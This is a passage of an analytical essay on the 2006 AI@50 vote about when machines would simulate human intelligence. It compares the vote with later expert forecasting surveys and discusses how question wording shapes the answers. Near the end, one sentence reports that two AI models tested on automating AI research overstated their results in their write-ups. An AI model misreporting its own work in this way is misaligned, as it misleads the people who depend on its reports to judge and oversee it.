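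The timing of the vote may also have mattered. Muehlhauser cites a report that McCarthy told a 2006 conference that AI "is harder than we thought", his main explanation for the disappointing results of the 1956 workshop. The conference was presumably AI@50, where McCarthy spoke on the first morning. If so, the audience heard one of the field's founders say this on the day it voted.

### What a single answer leaves out

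Müller and Bostrom's survey asked for the years by which respondents saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of human-level AI. Such answers show how uncertain each person is, but a single keypress does not. One voter might have seen a 45% chance of a full simulation by 2056 and a 55% chance by 2065, while another saw a 1% chance by 2056 and a 50% chance by 2500. If both gave their best guess, both would have pressed "more than 50 years", even though their forecasts would call for very different plans.

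"Never" is just as ambiguous. Someone certain that machines could not do it would have chosen that answer, but so might someone who saw a 40% chance that they eventually would. Sandberg and Bostrom could tell such people apart. Two of their 35 respondents implied that human-level AI was impossible, and three implied a chance of between 50% and 90% that it would ever arrive.

In their 2012–13 survey, Müller and Bostrom first asked which research approaches might contribute most to HLMI, and 17.8% of respondents ticked "No method will ever contribute to this aim". Yet only 4.1% answered "never" when asked for the year by which they saw a 50% chance of HLMI. Unless they skipped the second question, most of the people who had ruled out every method went on to name a year. They may have misread the option, or they may have found it harder to maintain a firm "never" when asked about probabilities.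 The AI@50 poll did not include a follow-up question of this kind.

The list of answers may also have pushed people towards later dates. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports an October 2023 survey that tested two ways of asking. Half of the respondents received fixed probabilities and gave the matching years. The other half received fixed years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and gave the matching probabilities. The forecast date for a 50% chance of machines outperforming people at every task was 17 years away with the first method and 34 with the second. The AI@50 list also used fixed periods, so it may have had a similar effect, although its voters did not give probabilities.

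### Michie's poll of 1972

The earliest known survey to compare it with is Donald Michie's, of British and American computer scientists working in or near the field. Powell (2023), in *The 'artificial intelligentsia' and its discontents*, traces the questionnaire to a meeting at Villa Serbelloni, on Lake Como, in June 1972. Michie gave participants one copy for the first day and another for the last, which would have shown whether the discussions changed their minds. The published AI@50 results come only from the first day, so they cannot show whether the talks changed anyone's opinion. Michie later sent the same questions to 67 computer scientists.

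Müller and Bostrom print Michie's results as percentages: 0% for 5 years, 1% for 10, 17% for 20, 19% for 50 and 25% for more than 50. These add up to only 62%, and they are almost certainly numbers of people that someone read off Michie's graph. In *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions*, Stuart gives nearly identical figures as counts: 0, 1, 16, 20 and 26, a total of 63. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, also has 63 respondents. The percentages that Muehlhauser took from a table published in 1973 match those counts to within a percentage point. The mistake makes it look as if only a quarter of the scientists polled in 1972 expected to wait more than 50 years, when about 41% did.

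With the counts corrected, 37 of Michie's 63 respondents (59%) expected computers with adult human intelligence within 50 years, while 19% at AI@50 expected a full simulation in that time. Michie does not seem to have offered "never" as an answer, so the 41% who gave late answers in his survey are best compared with the 81% at AI@50 who chose either "more than 50 years" or "never". The AI@50 audience was much more pessimistic than Michie's respondents had been 34 years earlier. This fits Muehlhauser's view that few experts after about 1973 discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect, partly because the early optimism had failed so visibly. The 59% were too optimistic, since their 50 years ended in 2022 without computers reaching adult human intelligence.

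Stuart uses Michie's poll to suggest that experts in general are more pessimistic than those who volunteer public predictions, but admits that it is a single data point. AI@50 could be a second data point, since most of the audience disagreed with Kurzweil, the best-known forecaster there.

### Surveys since 2005

The survey closest in time to AI@50 is William Bainbridge's from 2005. AI Impacts describes his 26 respondents as contributors to reports on nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science, few of whom worked in AI. Their median date for having the knowledge and computing power to build a machine equivalent to the human brain was 2085. In both polls, taken about a year apart, a small group from outside the AGI community gave a median later than 2056. This is some evidence that such views were common among technically educated people at the time, but neither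 group was a sample of AI researchers.

Later surveys mostly gave earlier dates.

| Survey | Respondents | What they were asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michie, 1972 | 63 computer scientists | Intelligence at adult human level | 59% within 50 years |
| Bainbridge, 2005 | 26 technology experts | A machine equivalent to the human brain | Median 2085 |
| AI@50, 2006 | 123 people at a conference | Simulating learning and every other aspect of human intelligence | 19% within 50 years, median later than 2056 |
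| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011 | 35 people at a conference | Replacing people in virtually all cognitive tasks | 50% chance by 2050 |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 of 549 people in four groups | Doing most professions as well as a typical person | 50% chance by 2040 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | 1,714 AI researchers | Doing every task better and more cheaply than people | 50% chance by 2047 |
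| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | 774 AI researchers | Doing every occupation better and more cheaply than people | 50% chance by 2116 |

The AI@50 vote and Müller and Bostrom's later survey asked different questions of different groups, so comparing them does not show that experts became more optimistic soon after 2006. The sharpest contrast is in the "never" answers, which made up 41% at AI@50 and 4% at the 50% level in the later survey. A machine could do most jobs and still lack several aspects of human intelligence, so some people who answered "never" at Dartmouth could have given a date for HLMI without changing their minds. Müller and Bostrom chose their definition partly to avoid the phrase "human-level intelligence", which they thought some respondents would resist. Their survey also included many AGI enthusiasts, as 72 of the 170 replies came from people who had attended AGI conferences.

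The presence of philosophers does not seem enough to explain the pessimism at AI@50. One of the four groups Müller and Bostrom surveyed had attended a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, where Hubert Dreyfus, a famous critic of the field, gave a keynote speech. The group consisted mostly of theorists who did no technical work and were often sceptical of claims that progress would be easy. The 43 who replied gave a median date of 2048 for a 50% chance of human-level AI, compared with 2040 for the AGI group and 2050 for the most-cited AI scientists. If theorists were generally as pessimistic as the AI@50 voters, this group should have given a clearly later date than the others.

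A demanding definition alone does not explain the AI@50 result either. Sandberg and Bostrom asked about machines that could replace people in virtually all cognitive tasks, including those needing scientific creativity, common sense or social skills. That is almost as broad as the AI@50 question, which said "every" and so allowed no exceptions, but the median 50% date was 2050 and only two of 35 people thought it impossible. Their respondents had also come to a conference about machine intelligence and, on average, rated their prior interest as close to a minor research focus. The definition and the selection of respondents probably both contributed to the AI@50 result, but nobody can say how much each did without a survey that varied one while holding the other fixed.

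The 2023 survey best shows how much wording alone can change the answers. Grace and colleagues received answers from 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues, 15% of those they contacted. They paid respondents and checked whether unusual people had been more likely to reply, but found no large effect. As in the survey's 2016 predecessor, the questions about tasks and occupations should have produced similar dates, but the question about tasks gave 2047 and the one about occupations gave 2116. That 69-year difference, among researchers selected in the same way, is larger than the difference between most of the surveys in the table. Comparing the AI@50 vote with a later survey therefore shows little about how opinion changed.

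Repeating the same question is a better way to measure changes in opinion. Between 2022 and 2023, the date for tasks moved from 2060 to 2047 and the date for occupations from 2164 to 2116. Opinion has probably moved further since. Grace and colleagues note that the median forecast for artificial general intelligence on Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, moved from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025. Metaculus forecasters are not a sample of AI researchers, but the two groups' forecasts had moved in the same direction before.

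### The votes and events up to December 2026

The six people who answered "within 10 years" were wrong, since their deadline passed in July 2016. The three who chose 11 to 25 years have until July 2031, and the 14 who chose 26 to 50 years have until July 2056. The 50 who chose "more than 50 years" will be wrong if the simulation arrives before then. The 50 who chose "never" will be wrong if it arrives at all, but they can't be proved right, because it could always arrive later.

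AI has already done some things that experts expected much later. Grace and colleagues reported that the researchers surveyed in 2023 expected AI to write a bestselling novel 20 years before it could prove publishable theorems or solve a long-standing mathematical problem, which put the mathematics in the 2040s at the earliest. *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (The Decoder, May 2026) reported that an OpenAI model had disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, which concerned how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The researchers surveyed in 2023 knew far more about modern AI than anyone at Dartmouth in 2006, and they were still wrong by well over a decade about one of its main abilities.

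The results are different for research in AI itself. Epoch AI, a research group, asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, despite thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. Both models also overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task, even though they had already seen the human method.

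Machines could solve an old mathematical problem without being able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, or fail one test and still be close to doing so. The AI@50 question does not list the aspects or set a standard for any of them. It does not specify whether a machine must match an average person or the best specialist, whether one system must do everything, or whether "simulate" means producing the same results or working in the same way. One judge could therefore reject a system for lacking a single ability, while another could accept it because it does nearly everything. If a judge decided that the AI of December 2026 qualified, three of the 123 voters would have been right and 120 wrong. Otherwise, six were wrong and the other 117 votes remain undecided.

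A more precise question would have been easier to score. Muehlhauser suggested defining HLMI as a machine that could match the median paid worker in 95% of the occupations listed by the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, with no more than six months of training and at no more than 10,000 times the worker's cost. People could still argue about individual jobs, but they would know what to test. He also expected that by the time a machine reached human level in the last of those occupations, it would be far better than people at most of the others. If he is right, AI will look superhuman in some fields and inadequate in others for some time before it meets such a definition, much as it does in 2026.
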